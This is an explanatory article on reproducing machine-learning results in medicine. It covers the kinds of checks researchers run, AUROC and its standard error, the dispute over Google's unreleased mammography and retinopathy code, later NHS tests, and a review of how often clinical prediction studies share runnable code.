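# Reproducing machine-learning results in medicine and other high-stakes fields: code, data and what their release can show

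## What it means to reproduce a machine-learning result

In machine learning, engineers give a program many worked examples of a task instead of writing out the rules, and the program adjusts itself until its answers mostly match the known ones. Medical researchers use it to find disease on scans and to estimate a patient's risk of dying; other teams use it to forecast wars or to drive cars. The evidence that such a system works is usually a score in a published paper. Reproducing the result roughly means that somebody outside the original team gets that score again.

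An outsider may be able to confirm such a score, but that does not by itself show that the system works for patients or the public. Beam, Manrai and Ghassemi (2020) point out in *Challenges to the Reproducibility of Machine Learning Models in Health Care* that a study can be reproducible and still be wrong. They think "there is likely no substitute for randomized clinical trials" in determining whether machine learning improves patients' health.

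### Training, testing and the usual scores

In 2020 the Radiological Society of North America (RSNA) held a competition to detect pulmonary embolism, a blood clot in the arteries of the lung. It published several thousand CT scans, with labels showing which patients had a clot and where. A model for this task is in effect a formula with millions of adjustable numbers, called weights. The training program feeds a scan into the model, compares the probability it produces with the label, and adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the error. It repeats this many times for all the scans in the training set.

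A model can do well on the scans it was trained on by memorising them, so researchers measure its performance on others. *A multitask deep learning approach for pulmonary embolism detection and identification* (Ma, Ferguson and colleagues, 2022) used 5,292 of the public scans for training, 1,000 for choosing settings, and another 1,000 as the test set. The scans used for choosing settings are called the "validation set", a term unrelated to external validation, which is explained below. The test score means little if there is leakage, a flaw that lets a model benefit during testing from information it would not have in real use.

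Hahlbohm, Starke and colleagues (2026), in *External validation of a top-ranked model from the RSNA pulmonary embolism detection*, tested one of the RSNA competition's models on 1,038 patients from a hospital in Dresden. The model flagged 411 of the 511 patients with a clot, a sensitivity of 80%, and cleared 510 of the 527 without one, a specificity of 97%.

Positive predictive value is the share of flagged people who have the condition. In Dresden that was 411 out of 428, or 96%, partly because Hahlbohm and colleagues had put together a group in which about half the patients had a clot. If only 100 of every 1,000 scanned patients had one, the same sensitivity and specificity would produce about 80 correct flags and 29 false ones, and the positive predictive value would fall to 73%. The drop was much larger for a breast-ultrasound model in *Predicting Very Early-Stage Breast Cancer in BI-RADS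 3 Lesions of Large Population*, even though sensitivity and specificity stayed near or above 80% in both groups of patients. In the group where 16 of 32 patients had cancer, 13 of the 15 flagged patients had it, compared with 11 of 45 in the group where 14 of 218 did.

All three measures depend on a cut-off, the probability above which the model flags a patient, but the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) does not. It is the chance that the model ranks a random patient with the condition above a random patient without it, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is a perfect ranking. In *The Meaning and Use of the Area under a Receiver Operating Characteristic*, Hanley and McNeil (1982) calculate it by hand for a reader who rated 109 CT images, 51 abnormal and 58 normal, on a five-point scale of suspicion. Pairing each abnormal image with each normal one gives 2,958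 pairs. A pair earns one point if the abnormal image got the higher rating and half a point for a tie. The reader scored about 2,642 points, for an AUROC of 2,642/2,958, or 0.893.

The AUROC depends only on how a model ranks patients, so it can miss serious faults. A model that predicted exactly half of every patient's true risk would have the same AUROC as one that predicted the true risk. The cut-off can also work badly when the ranking is good. *NeuroPlast* tested a pneumonia model, trained on chest X-rays of children in Guangzhou, on images from Qatar and Bangladesh. Its AUROC was still 0.949, but its specificity was 59%, so it raised a false alarm for about four in ten people without pneumonia.

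### Four kinds of check

*Reproduction* means obtaining a study's reported results again from the authors' own code and data. The clot competition made this about as easy as it can be. Its rules made the entries' code public, and according to RSNA's *Pulmonary Embolism Detection Challenge*, the physician Ian Pan won an award for the clarity and completeness of his code. Pan's entry, which came second, is the one that went to Dresden. A checker would download his code and the public scans, run the code on the scans, and see whether the AUROC matched the 0.89 Pan reported.

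Reproduction can fail simply because training involves chance, for instance in the starting weights. Unless researchers fix the random seed, the number that controls those choices, each run ends with a different model. Beam and colleagues cite a study from outside medicine in which changing the seed inflated estimated performance as much as twofold. A successful reproduction repeats any mistakes in the code. In *The C-index illusion*, da Silva and Alvares (2026) reran another team's simulation and matched its main figures to within 0.0005, then noted that an error in that team's code "would be inherited rather than caught".

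The remedy for that is *reimplementation*, in which a second team writes new code from the paper's description and checks whether it gives the same results. The second team is unlikely to make the same mistake, so agreement is stronger evidence. Disagreement is hard to interpret, though, as it is when a team retrains somebody else's method. Ma and colleagues retrained the competition's winning method on the public scans, as a baseline for their own, and got an AUROC of only 0.59 for telling whether an examination was free of clots. But Hahlbohm and colleagues report that the winner's finished model scored up to 0.96 when another group tested it on outside patients. The method may depend on details that were lost in the retraining, or Ma and colleagues may have tuned it less carefully than their own, and we can't tell which from the two scores.

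*External validation* tests a finished model, without retraining it, on patients from a place or time not used to build it. Hahlbohm and colleagues did this with Pan's model and got an AUROC of 0.94, better than the original 0.89. Such an improvement is unusual. They cite a review in which 81% of algorithms did worse on outside data, and nearly a quarter lost at least 0.1. Some of the improvement may come from excluding patients with ambiguous radiology reports, who were presumably the harder cases. They also chose the cut-off on the same Dresden patients, which tends to inflate sensitivity and specificity. However, when they reviewed the 17 false alarms, they found that five were real clots that the original labelling had missed.

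*Replication* tests the claim rather than the particular model. The claim here is that a program trained on CT scans can detect lung clots, so a replication would collect new scans, train a new model and test it. Ma and colleagues cite something close to a replication, a separately designed model that had an AUROC of 0.84 on its own test set and 0.85 on an outside one.

The clot detectors did well on both of these checks, but a model and the claim behind it can get very different results. Early in the COVID-19 pandemic Li Yan and colleagues reported, in *An interpretable mortality prediction model for COVID-19 patients*, that three blood measurements predicted death with more than 90% accuracy among patients in Wuhan. *Severity and mortality prediction models to triage Indian COVID-19 patients* gives the finished model's accuracy in 120 Indian patients as 88% for death but 65% for severity.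 The model failed in a Dutch group. Two studies with new models bear on the claim itself. *Prognostic value of serum/plasma neurofilament light chain for COVID‐19‐associated mortality* describes a model built from the same three measurements plus age and sex. Its AUROC was 0.91 in the patients used to build it and 0.60 in a third group, where it was no longer distinguishable from guessing. But *Reliable and Interpretable Mortality Prediction With Strong Foresight in COVID-19 Patients*, a Chinese and German study, again found that one of the three, the enzyme lactic dehydrogenase, separated most of those who died from those who lived.

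None of the four checks measures whether patients are better off. A hospital can install an accurate clot detector and see no change. Hahlbohm and colleagues cite a study in an emergency department that found no significant effect on reporting times or patient turnaround nine months after the software was installed.

Authors do not agree on what to call these checks. The US National Academies, quoted in *Defining Replicability of Prediction Rules* (2023), use "replicability" only for studies that each obtained their own data. The Association for Computing Machinery, a society of computer scientists, requires only a different team and a different experimental setup for replicability, according to *Reproducibility in Machine Learning-Driven Research* (2023), so running new code on the original data might qualify. *Reproducibility in Machine Learning for Health* (2019) calls a study fully reproducible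 only if its results also hold up on resampled data and in new settings that fit the same description. *Reproducibility in machine learning for medical imaging* (2022) notes that some authors use "reproducibility" and "replicability" with opposite meanings, and treats them as synonyms.

The most important of these disagreements is over whether a reproduced result must also be correct. *What is Reproducibility in Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning Research?* (2024) requires outsiders to confirm that the original finding is right, whether they reuse the code or write their own. A rerun that returns the same wrong number would not count as a reproduction under this definition, but it would under the narrower one used by Beam and colleagues. Their usage seems more practical because it separates whether the code produces a number from whether that number is right. Gundersen, in *Improving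 reproducibility of artificial intelligence research to increase trust and productivity*, draws the same distinction by grading the checks. Running the same code on the same data on a second computer shows only that the result holds on different computers. Reaching the same conclusion with new code and new data supports a much broader claim.

### What a full release contains

Which check an outsider can carry out depends on what the authors hand over. Many release nothing, and others only some of these parts:

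| Part of the release | What a checker can do with it alone |
|---|---|
| Data preparation code | See whom the authors excluded and how they divided the patients; look for leakage |
| Training code | Read the exact settings; train a fresh model on other data |
| Evaluation code | See how the authors calculated the scores; score a different model the same way |
| Model weights | Run the finished model on new patients, given a description of its structure and inputs |
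| Software versions | Rebuild the original computing environment, though there is nothing yet to run in it |
| Data, or a route to it | Look for duplicates and wrong labels; attempt a reimplementation |
| Predictions for each patient, with the true outcomes | Recalculate every score and its margin of error |

Papers tend to describe data preparation briefly. Ma and colleagues give the total number of scans as 7,279, but their three groups add up to 7,292. The difference of 13 is probably harmless, but readers can't tell from the paper's text which figure is right, and they could with the script that divided the scans.

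External validation cannot begin without the model's weights or, for a simple model, the coefficients in its equation. *Predicting clinical outcomes among hospitalized COVID-19 patients using both local and published* describes a hospital team that wanted to try published COVID-19 models on its own patients but could use only eight. Some of the others needed laboratory tests that the hospital seldom ordered or unusual ways of grading scans, and some papers did not describe their coefficients well enough.

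Software versions matter because many settings are left at their defaults. Beam and colleagues warn that a default may change from one version of a software library to the next, so two people can run the same code and reach substantially different conclusions. Gundersen adds that the hardware should be recorded too.

Authors most easily overlook the last row of the table. *When Does an AUROC Comparison Survive a Change in Population Mix?* (2026), which studied language models and not patients, used only scores that another team had released, so nobody had to run the model again. However, the released files did not record the exact version of the model or the code that had produced the scores. An outsider with such a file can find a mistake in the arithmetic but can't tell whether leakage inflated the predictions. For a hospital that can't release its records, a table of predictions and outcomes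 may be the easiest useful thing to share, because it reveals much less about each patient.

### When two scores count as the same

If a paper reports a score of 0.85 and a checker gets 0.83, whether that is a failure depends on the kind of check. With the same weights, patients and software, the scores should agree almost to the last digit, so a gap of 0.02 means that something differs. After retraining, some drift is normal, and there is no standard for how much to allow. Da Silva and Alvares rebuilt three published models from outside medicine and found that none of the papers had set a tolerance. They counted a gap of up to 0.01 as a strict match and up to 0.03 as an approximate one, and they admit that they chose these limits after seeing the results.

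With new patients there is a proper calculation, because the luck of who ends up in the sample follows known rules. Hanley and McNeil give the standard error of an AUROC, the typical size of its chance error, as

$$SE = \sqrt{\frac{\theta(1-\theta) + (n_A - 1)(Q_1 - \theta^2) + (n_N - 1)(Q_2 - \theta^2)}{n_A\, n_N}}$$

Here $\theta$ is the AUROC, $n_A$ is the number of patients with the condition and $n_N$ is the number without it. $Q_1$ is the chance that two random patients with the condition both rank above a random patient without it, and $Q_2$ is the chance that a random patient with the condition ranks above two random patients without it. Hanley and McNeil approximate them as $Q_1 = \theta/(2-\theta)$ and $Q_2 = 2\theta^2/(1+\theta)$.

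Take an AUROC of 0.85, measured on 100 patients with the condition and 900 without:

- $Q_1 = 0.85/1.15 = 0.7391$ and $Q_2 = 1.445/1.85 = 0.7811$, while $\theta^2 = 0.7225$.
- The three terms on top are 0.13, 1.65 and 52.66, which add up to 54.44.
- Dividing by 90,000 and taking the square root gives a standard error of 0.0246.

A 95% interval reaches 1.96 standard errors either way, about 0.05, so it runs from roughly 0.80 to 0.90. Now let a second team test the same model on another 1,000 patients with the same mix. Both scores carry a chance error, and the standard error of the difference between them is $\sqrt{2} \times 0.0246 = 0.035$. Multiplied by 1.96, that is 0.068. Two sound tests of one unchanged model can therefore differ by almost 0.07 through chance alone, and about one pair in twenty will differ by more. (This holds for separate groups of patients. Two models tested on the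 same patients share much of their luck, and smaller gaps between them can be real.)

Nearly all of the uncertainty comes from the 100 patients who have the condition. Another 900 healthy people would lower the standard error only from 0.0246 to 0.0244, whereas another 100 patients with the condition would lower it to 0.0177. So a paper's total number of patients is a poor guide to how precise its AUROC is.

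The Dresden test had 511 patients with a clot, so its result is much more precise. For an AUROC of 0.94, the formula gives a 95% interval of about 0.925 to 0.955, close to the 0.92 to 0.95 that Hahlbohm and colleagues obtained by resampling their patients. Chance variation in the Dresden sample is too small to explain the whole gap from Pan's 0.89. Chance variation in Pan's test may explain part of it. The exclusion of ambiguous cases or the thinner CT slices in Dresden may also contribute, but the formula doesn't account for either.

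## Google's medical-imaging studies: results published without the code

The Dresden team could test Ian Pan's clot detector because the competition's rules had made his code public. Google was under no such rule when it reported in *Nature* in January 2020 that its program read mammograms (breast X-rays) more accurately than radiologists did. The paper, *International evaluation of an AI system for breast cancer screening* by McKinney and colleagues, did not include the training code or the model's weights. Nine months later, 31 scientists objected in the same journal, and McKinney and colleagues replied.

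### The breast-screening study

In Britain two people read each mammogram, while in the United States one radiologist normally does. If the British readers disagree, others arbitrate (some centres arbitrate every case that either reader flags). McKinney and colleagues ran their system on past mammograms from 25,856 British and 3,097 American women and compared its decisions with those radiologists had made at the time. They followed the women's records past the next round of screening, so they could also count cancers that the original readers had missed.

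The system's false-positive rate (healthy women flagged) was 5.7 percentage points lower than the American radiologists', and its false-negative rate (women with cancer cleared) was 9.4 points lower. In Britain, where the comparison was with the first reader only, the improvements were 1.2 and 2.7 points. The British set contained about 400 cancers, so 2.7 points is roughly 11 women. Against the final British decision, made after the second reader and arbitration, McKinney and colleagues claimed only that the system was not meaningfully worse.

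The researchers also had six radiologists read 500 of the American cases under test conditions, and the system's AUROC was 0.115 higher than the radiologists' average. A version trained only on data from British women made fewer errors than the radiologists on the American cases. This is some evidence that the method works in a new country, though the same team also ran that test. In a simulation of British double reading, the system reduced the second reader's workload by 88% without a meaningful loss of accuracy.

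Nobody outside the team could reproduce these results. McKinney and colleagues wrote that they could not release the training code because it had "a large number of dependencies on internal tooling, infrastructure and hardware", meaning it needed other Google software and machines to run. They said their written description was detailed enough for others to rebuild the system with public software. The American mammograms belonged to a hospital system, and the British ones came under a licence.

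### The objection

In *Transparency and reproducibility in artificial intelligence*, Haibe-Kains, Adam and colleagues (2020) complained that outsiders could not check whether the results were right. They did not claim that the results were wrong. They argued that other researchers need the code itself, because a description in words can hide much of a model's complexity, and small details of the code can have marked effects on training and on the final scores.

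They then checked whether the description was as complete as McKinney and colleagues had said. The system combined three models, one each for lesions, breasts and whole cases. Haibe-Kains and colleagues looked for six basic training settings for each:

| Setting | What it controls | Lesion model | Breast model | Case model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learning rate | How far each correction moves the weights | Missing | 0.0001 | Missing |
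| Learning rate schedule | How the learning rate changes during training | Missing | Stated | Missing |
| Optimizer | The rule that turns errors into corrections | Stochastic gradient descent with momentum | Adam | Missing |
| Momentum | How much of the last correction carries over | Missing | Not applicable | Not applicable |
| Batch size | Number of examples per correction | 4 | Unclear | 2 |
| Epochs | Length of training | Missing | 120,000 | Missing |

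McKinney and colleagues clearly gave seven of the 16 settings that apply. They also left out the settings for augmentation, which randomly alters the training images to make them more varied. Anyone rebuilding the system would have to guess every setting that was unclear or missing.

Haibe-Kains and colleagues considered Google's internal tooling a minor obstacle to releasing the code. Programmers can package code with everything it depends on in a "container" that runs on other people's computers. If that was too difficult, the team could still have published the code for people to read, with a few artificial or public images to show how the program handles new data. It could also have shared the trained model. The model's weights can reveal something about the patients in the training set, but the critics pointed to differential privacy, a family of techniques that limits how much a model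 can reveal about any one person.

They asked for less on data than on code, accepting that privacy rules restrict the sharing of patients' records. They noted that McKinney and colleagues had properly disclosed the licences. For data that must stay private, they wanted authors to release the model's predictions together with the true labels, and at a minimum to let some independent, highly trained investigators see the data and verify the analysis. But they wrote that privacy should not become "a way to distract from the requirement to release code".

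Haibe-Kains and his colleagues took genomics as their model for medicine, because researchers there have shared complicated code and sensitive data for decades under clear, enforced rules. They thought the standard should be even higher where lives are at stake, and warned that inaccessible code and data can lead to unwarranted or even harmful clinical trials. In their view, withholding the materials had turned a scientific publication into the "promotion of a closed technology". Haibe-Kains was milder in a statement from UHN, his hospital network in Toronto, titled *Scientists voice concerns call for transparency and reproducibility in AI research*. He said that full access to a study's details was "not yet a widespread criterion" in computational research.

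### Google's reply

In their published reply, McKinney and colleagues thanked the critics for pointing out the missing settings. They also issued an addendum to the 2020 paper that supplied those settings and described the augmentation in more detail. The critics were right about this, since the original description was not enough to rebuild the system.

McKinney and colleagues had said in January that they could not release the code. In October they still declined, but now said that releasing it would not be much use. Most of their work built on software that Google had already made public, including standard image-recognition networks and tools for augmentation. Much of the rest, they wrote, moved data in and out or coordinated training across Google's computers, and was "of scant scientific value" to outsiders.

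That is reasonable for the coordination software but much less so for the data-handling code, which is one of the first places to look for leakage. The public components are general-purpose and contain nothing about how the team selected its patients, so they don't help find leakage, and the critics had the better argument here too.

McKinney and colleagues had several reasons for not releasing the finished model:

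- Regulators commonly classify such software as a medical device, and people could misuse a device released without oversight.
- It was unsettled who would be liable for harm.
- Developing medical technology has to remain "a sustainable venture", as it is for drugs and hardware.
- Attackers might extract information about patients from the weights, and researchers did not yet know how to prevent this reliably.

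The privacy concern is a real difficulty, because differential privacy, the remedy critics proposed, usually reduces accuracy somewhat. The regulatory argument is weaker, because it applies to a finished model that a clinic could run, not to training code. Google could have supplied even the model to a few research groups under contract, which would have allowed external validation with little risk to patients. The commercial motive was probably substantial. According to *AI Mammogram Diagnosis Under Real-World Conditions*, Google licensed the system to the breast-imaging company iCAD in late 2022, and the two signed a 20-year worldwide agreement the following year. A company may well have good business reasons to keep a product closed, but its published results are still harder to check.

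Google's position was strongest on data. Its largest source was OPTIMAM, a British database of mammograms that Google had helped to fund and that any researcher can apply to use. Another group had already published results based on it. The American hospital had shared its records with Google after an ethics board judged the risk to patients minimal, and Google had no right to pass them on. McKinney and colleagues added that a rule restricting research to the small public collections of mammograms would give a very limited picture of how a model performs in clinics, but they did not respond to the proposal to release predictions and labels.

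### Rebuilding Google's retinal model from its description

A researcher with access to OPTIMAM but without Google's code or weights could at most attempt a reimplementation. Voets, Møllersen and Bongo, three researchers in Norway, had already tried this with another Google model in *Reproduction study using public data* (2019). In 2016, Gulshan and colleagues had reported in the medical journal *JAMA* that the model could detect diabetic retinopathy, damage to the retina caused by diabetes, in photographs of the back of the eye. Its AUROC was 0.99 on both test sets. Google had not published the source code, so the Norwegian team wrote their own.

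They followed the published method closely. They used the same network design, started from weights trained on the same collection of everyday pictures, shrank the photographs to the same 299 by 299 pixels, and averaged the predictions of ten networks, as Gulshan and colleagues had. The original training images were private, so they used photographs from EyePACS, one of Google's sources, that the competition website Kaggle had made public.

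| | Gulshan and colleagues | Voets and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Images for training and tuning | 118,419, from EyePACS and three Indian hospitals | 57,146, from EyePACS through Kaggle |
| Grading of the images | Ophthalmologists regraded them, several times over | One existing grade per image |
| What the model had to detect | Moderate or worse retinopathy, or swelling of the central retina | Moderate or worse retinopathy |
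| AUROC on EyePACS images | 0.991 (private test set) | 0.951 (Kaggle test set) |
| AUROC on Messidor-2, a public benchmark | 0.990 | 0.853 |

Chance does not explain the gaps, since the 95% interval for the rebuilt model's Messidor-2 score runs from 0.835 to 0.871, well below the original model's 0.990. The difference would also matter in a clinic. At the cut-off chosen for high sensitivity, the original model detected 96.1% of the Messidor-2 cases and cleared 93.9% of the rest, while the rebuilt one detected 81.8% and cleared 71.2%.

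Voets and colleagues give four possible reasons: their images and grades were different, Google may have tuned its settings better for its own data, the original study may contain errors, or they may have misread the method. They could not tell which was responsible. The grading seems the most likely cause. If a single grader mislabelled some test images, even a perfect model would be marked wrong on them. The Messidor-2 grades also applied to patients rather than single photographs. If a patient had one diseased eye and one healthy eye, both eyes were given the worse grade, so a model that correctly cleared the healthy eye would be counted as having missed a case.

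In private correspondence, the Google team said it thought the training images mattered more. It thought the Norwegian model had probably adapted to the cameras and patients of a single collection, and said that in its own past experiments this had changed the AUROC by as much as 0.10. A change that large would account for most of the 0.137 shortfall on Messidor-2, but Voets and colleagues could not inspect the experiments behind the figure.

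There is also evidence that settings affected the results. In *Replication study*, an earlier version of the work, Voets, Møllersen and Bongo (2018) had to guess how Google rescaled the brightness values of its images before training, because the original paper did not specify it. They tried three common methods. Depending on the method, the AUROC ranged from 0.86 to 0.94 on the Kaggle test set and from 0.75 to 0.80 on Messidor-2. A choice that authors could easily think too minor to mention therefore changed the AUROC by up to 0.08.

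In the 2018 version, they attributed the failure to "insufficient level of detail in the method description". In the 2019 version, after corresponding with Google, they thought the data and the grading were probably the cause. Both explanations seem reasonable, and the scores alone give no reason to prefer one.

Google could have helped narrow down the cause of the lower scores by releasing its code and model, without releasing any patient's photographs. With the original training code, Voets and colleagues could have trained Google's own method on the Kaggle images. If it had also scored about 0.95 and 0.85, the data or grades would be the likely cause. A score near 0.99 would have suggested a problem with the settings or a mistake in the reimplementation. They could also have tested Google's finished model on their version of Messidor-2, where a low score would have suggested a problem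 with that version's grades. These possible tests are perhaps the best practical support for the critics' view that the need to keep data private does not justify withholding code.

The failed attempt did not show that the original model was bad, and Voets and colleagues say they do not believe it invalidates the main findings. Other teams had already built retinopathy detectors that performed well, and US regulators approved one of them, IDx-DR, in 2018. Google's algorithm later did well on new patients. *Deep learning versus human graders for classifying diabetic retinopathy severity* describes a test on 25,326 images from Thailand's national screening programme, with a panel of international specialists setting the correct answers. The algorithm had a sensitivity of 97% and a specificity of 96%, compared with 74% and 98% for the human graders. This test is much stronger evidence about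 the model than a reimplementation could have provided, whether the reimplementation succeeded or failed.

### Later tests of the breast-screening system

The breast-screening system has also had larger tests since 2020. Two studies published together in March 2026 used version 1.2, an update of the 2020 system. Neither was independent of Google, whose staff co-wrote both. Google Research's *Improving breast cancer screening workflows with machine learning* describes the work as a partnership with several organisations in Britain's National Health Service (NHS).

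In *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening*, Kelly, Wilson and colleagues (2026) ran the system on past mammograms from 115,973 women at five British screening services. They replaced any woman whose images Google had already used to train or test it. The system had a sensitivity of 54.1% and a specificity of 94.3%, compared with 43.7% and 95.2% for the first human reader. The sensitivities look low because the researchers counted every cancer found within 39 months, including many that no reader had seen at the time. When they counted only the cancers found at that screening, the system's sensitivity was 91.3%.

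In this group the system flagged about 200 more women with cancer than the first reader, and about 1,000 more women without it. In 2020 McKinney and colleagues had reported that the system produced fewer false positives than the first British reader. Kelly and colleagues deliberately chose cut-offs that favoured sensitivity, so the reversal does not necessarily mean that the model had got worse. It does show that the system does not always produce fewer false positives than the first reader. The result also depended on the patient. Among women attending for the first time, the system flagged only 7.1% and the first reader 11.8%.

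Kelly and colleagues then connected the system to two London services, covering 12 sites, during the winter of 2023–24. It read 9,266 current cases without influencing anyone's care. The researchers wanted the share of women it flagged to stay within two percentage points of the first reader's, but it flagged 11.3% at one service, against 3.8% for the first reader, and 12.3% against 5.3% at the other. After about two weeks, they therefore raised the cut-offs for flagging. The rates became 6.7% against 4.7% at the first service, which just met the target, and 10.0% against 4.7% at the second, which missed it by a wide margin.

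The AUROC for single breasts was 0.98 throughout. The system still ranked the images well, but there was a problem with the cut-offs, which the team had set using mammograms from around 2016. Since then the services had changed equipment, and the human readers had become more reluctant to flag women. In the older data, the system had already flagged 10.9% of women imaged on a newer model of X-ray machine, compared with 6.3% on its predecessor. Publishing the code in 2020 would not have revealed this, because somebody had to run the system on current patients. With the weights, a hospital could have done that without waiting for Google.

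The companion study concerned what happens when people can overrule the system. Warren, Venton and colleagues (2026), in *Impact of using artificial intelligence as a second reader in breast screening*, took the records of 50,000 women from two London centres and replaced the second human reader with the system. Whenever a centre's rules called for arbitration, pairs of human readers decided the case. (The system could not process about 9% of the women, who would still need two human readers.)

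The final decisions were about as accurate as those made with two human readers. Sensitivity was 49.2% with the system and 48.0% without it, and specificity was 96.8% with it and 96.5% without. The centres would need 46% fewer ordinary readings but 53% more arbitrations. Assuming that an arbitration takes five times as long as an ordinary reading, Warren and colleagues estimate that total reading time would fall by 40%. That would be valuable in a country with 29% fewer radiologists than it needs, according to Imperial College London's *New research conducted using Google AI can match or exceed radiologists*.

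However, arbitration eliminated most of the extra detections. Before arbitration, a human reader paired with the system flagged 32% of the women whose cancer would appear between two screenings, compared with 15% for two human readers. After arbitration, the figures fell to 8.8% and 5.9%. Kelly and colleagues estimated that using the system as second reader would increase the number of cancers detected by at least 17.7%, but their estimate did not include arbitration. Warren and colleagues included it and found 7.8 cancers per 1,000 women instead of 7.6, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

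The arbitrators had some reason to overrule the system. They did so for 93 women who had cancer or would soon be diagnosed with it, and experts had marked the tumour's location for 84 of them. In 36 of the 84, the system had flagged the right woman but marked the wrong place, so its evidence probably looked unconvincing. Many of the 93 also had earlier mammograms, which the arbitrators could compare with the new ones but the system did not use. However, the arbitrators also dismissed the system's finding in 24 women where it had marked the cancer correctly and nothing else.

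Neither study affected any woman's treatment, so neither could measure a benefit to patients. A randomized trial in Sweden has done so with another company's system. A much larger British study, EDITH, began in Cambridgeshire in November 2026 and will involve nearly 700,000 women over three years, according to CNA's *England launches world's largest AI-aided breast cancer screening trial* (2026). HospiMedica's *AI boosts breast cancer detection and cuts screening workload* says that EDITH will compare different AI tools at 30 sites and draw on the two Google studies. At least one radiologist will still read every mammogram, Zhang (2026) reports in Xinhua's *英国启动大规模AI辅助乳腺癌筛查试验*. Zhang does not name the AI tools, so Google's system may not be among them. The NHS will change its screening only if the evidence shows that reading with AI is as safe and effective as the current method.

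## Nearly 4,000 clinical prediction studies: how much code is shared and whether it can be run

Google's refusal to release its code caused a public dispute, but keeping code private is normal in medicine. In *Code Sharing In Prediction Model Research* (*Nature Medicine*, 2026), Sounack, Giancotti and colleagues reviewed 3,967 studies of clinical prediction models, which estimate a patient's chance of having or developing a condition. Of these studies, 482 (12.2%) shared code. The review is the largest count of its kind, and it also covers what the shared code contained.

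### How the review worked

Sounack and colleagues started from papers that cited TRIPOD, a checklist for reporting prediction models, or its 2024 update, TRIPOD+AI. The medical database PubMed listed 6,658 such papers by 11 August 2025. They excluded 1,407 whose full text they could not retrieve from PubMed's open-access collection, and another 1,284 that did not develop, update or validate a prediction model. Authors who cite a reporting checklist presumably report more carefully than most, so the rate for all prediction studies is probably below 12.2%.

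GPT-5.2, a language model from OpenAI, screened each paper for eligibility and searched it for a link to the study's code. A separate program then downloaded the linked repositories, and GPT-5.2 checked them for 14 features, such as a README file (a page of instructions), a licence and a list of required software.

Two reviewers also read 500 of the papers. They agreed with 98% of the model's decisions to classify a paper as eligible, and the model identified 98% of the papers they considered eligible. It also found 36 of the 39 code references they had found. When the team examined the disagreements about code, nearly all came from problems with the human labels.

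The model was less reliable at classifying repositories, which the reviewers checked on a sample of only 29. It made no mistakes about README files and licences. But when it labelled a repository as listing its dependencies (the other software that the code needs), the reviewers agreed only 62% of the time. It never missed such a list, so its errors overstated how many repositories had one. If the same error rate holds for all the repositories, about 23% list their dependencies, rather than the 37.6% that Sounack and colleagues report.

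### How much code is left at each step

Most studies drop out at the start, and many of the rest drop out later:

| | Studies or repositories | Share of the 3,967 studies |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction studies reviewed | 3,967 | 100% |
| Shared code in some form | 482 | 12.2% |
| Repository downloaded and containing code | 380 | 9.6% |
| Repository lists its dependencies | about 143 | 3.6% |
| Repository also gives version requirements | about 82 | 2.1% |

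In 75 of the 482 studies, the researchers said that their code was in an appendix, and another 27 used a hosting site that the download program could not handle. Sounack and colleagues counted these without checking them. They did not count 40 papers, about one link in eleven, whose links led to no code, usually because the repository was private or the address was wrong.

Code sharing has become more common, rising from 2 of 44 studies (4.5%) in 2016 to 14.5% of studies in 2024 and 15.8% in 2025. Rates vary much more between journals than between years. Of the 71 journals with more than ten studies in the review, 17 had no studies that shared code, while the rate was 71% in *Nature Communications*, 57% in *npj Digital Medicine*, and 53% in both *PLOS Medicine* and *PLOS Digital Health*. All four give authors guidance on sharing code, but each had fewer than 30 studies in the review. A high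 sharing rate did not necessarily go with better repositories.

Code sharing also varied with the checklist that authors cited. TRIPOD+AI includes an item on whether the analysis code is available, which the original TRIPOD checklist lacks. Among the 2025 papers, 29.7% of those citing TRIPOD+AI shared code, compared with 11.8% of those citing only TRIPOD. Authors who choose the AI version probably do more programming and may publish in different journals, so it is hard to tell how much of this gap the checklist caused.

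Sharing is much more common in machine learning itself, and patient privacy can explain only part of the gap. *RECLAIM* (Salunkhe, Ding and colleagues, 2026) used a language model to check 687 papers from NeurIPS 2025, a leading machine-learning conference, for released code and public data. About 77% had both.

### Why shared code may not run

Sounack and colleagues counted features that make code easier to rerun, but they did not run any of it. Code in a repository with all of these features could still fail to run. They cite an earlier study that tried to run thousands of Jupyter notebooks (files that mix code with its output) linked to biomedical papers and found that only 5.3% ran from start to finish.

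A programmer can fix some causes quickly. For example, the reviewers found scripts with hard-coded file paths, which tell the program to look for data in a folder that exists only on the author's computer.

Missing version numbers are more serious, and about 78% of the repositories gave none. If a newer version of a library has removed a function, the program crashes and the checker knows something is wrong. A changed default is worse because the program still runs. Scikit-learn, a widely used machine-learning library, includes random forests, which average the predictions of many decision trees. The default number of trees was 10 before version 0.22 and has been 100 since. A script that doesn't specify the number now trains a different model without warning.

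Of the 286 repositories whose code involves chance, 64.3% fixed the random seed. For the other 102 or so, rerunning the code may not give exactly the published score. A checker can still run the code 50 times and see whether the published score falls within the range of results. A score well above that range would suggest that it came from a lucky run.

Only 8.4% of the repositories stated what hardware the code needs. A model may not fit in a smaller machine's memory. Even when it does, graphics processors can add long lists of numbers in a varying order, which changes the rounding. Over thousands of training steps, these differences can grow and produce a slightly different model.

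### Patient selection in intensive care

Anyone checking a result also needs to know which patients the study included, and papers often leave this unclear. Johnson, Pollard and Mark (2017), in *Reproducibility in critical care*, tested this with MIMIC, a database of intensive-care records from a Boston hospital that researchers anywhere can apply to use. Because everyone draws on the same records, a study's description should be enough to select the same patients. They tried to do this for 38 experiments from 28 published studies that predicted death.

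In half of the experiments, the patient group that Johnson and colleagues rebuilt was at least 25% larger or smaller than the published one. In the worst case, the original study reported 10,202 patients and the rebuilt group had 21,969. The criteria they list for that study are an age over 18, more than six clinical notes and more than 100 words of notes in total. Presumably another rule had removed thousands of patients, and the paper did not state it clearly enough for others to apply.

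Johnson and colleagues could guess at some of the missing rules. Three studies of longer-term survival reported death rates at least ten percentage points lower than in the rebuilt groups, probably because they had left out patients who died in hospital. Their authors may have thought this too obvious to mention. Leaving such rules out makes the scores hard to interpret. In one of the three studies, the original model had an AUROC of 0.74 for death within a year, while a standard method that Johnson and colleagues applied to their rebuilt group scored 0.85. Readers can't tell whether the second model was better or its patients were easier to predict.

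Papers also omitted smaller details, such as how long a patient had to stay to be included and how they handled repeat stays in intensive care. Some studies covered only "medical" intensive-care patients, which could mean patients in the medical unit or patients under the care of its doctors, which are different groups. One of the closest matches, 10,696 patients against a published 10,066, was for a study whose lead author had described the selection at length in a PhD thesis.

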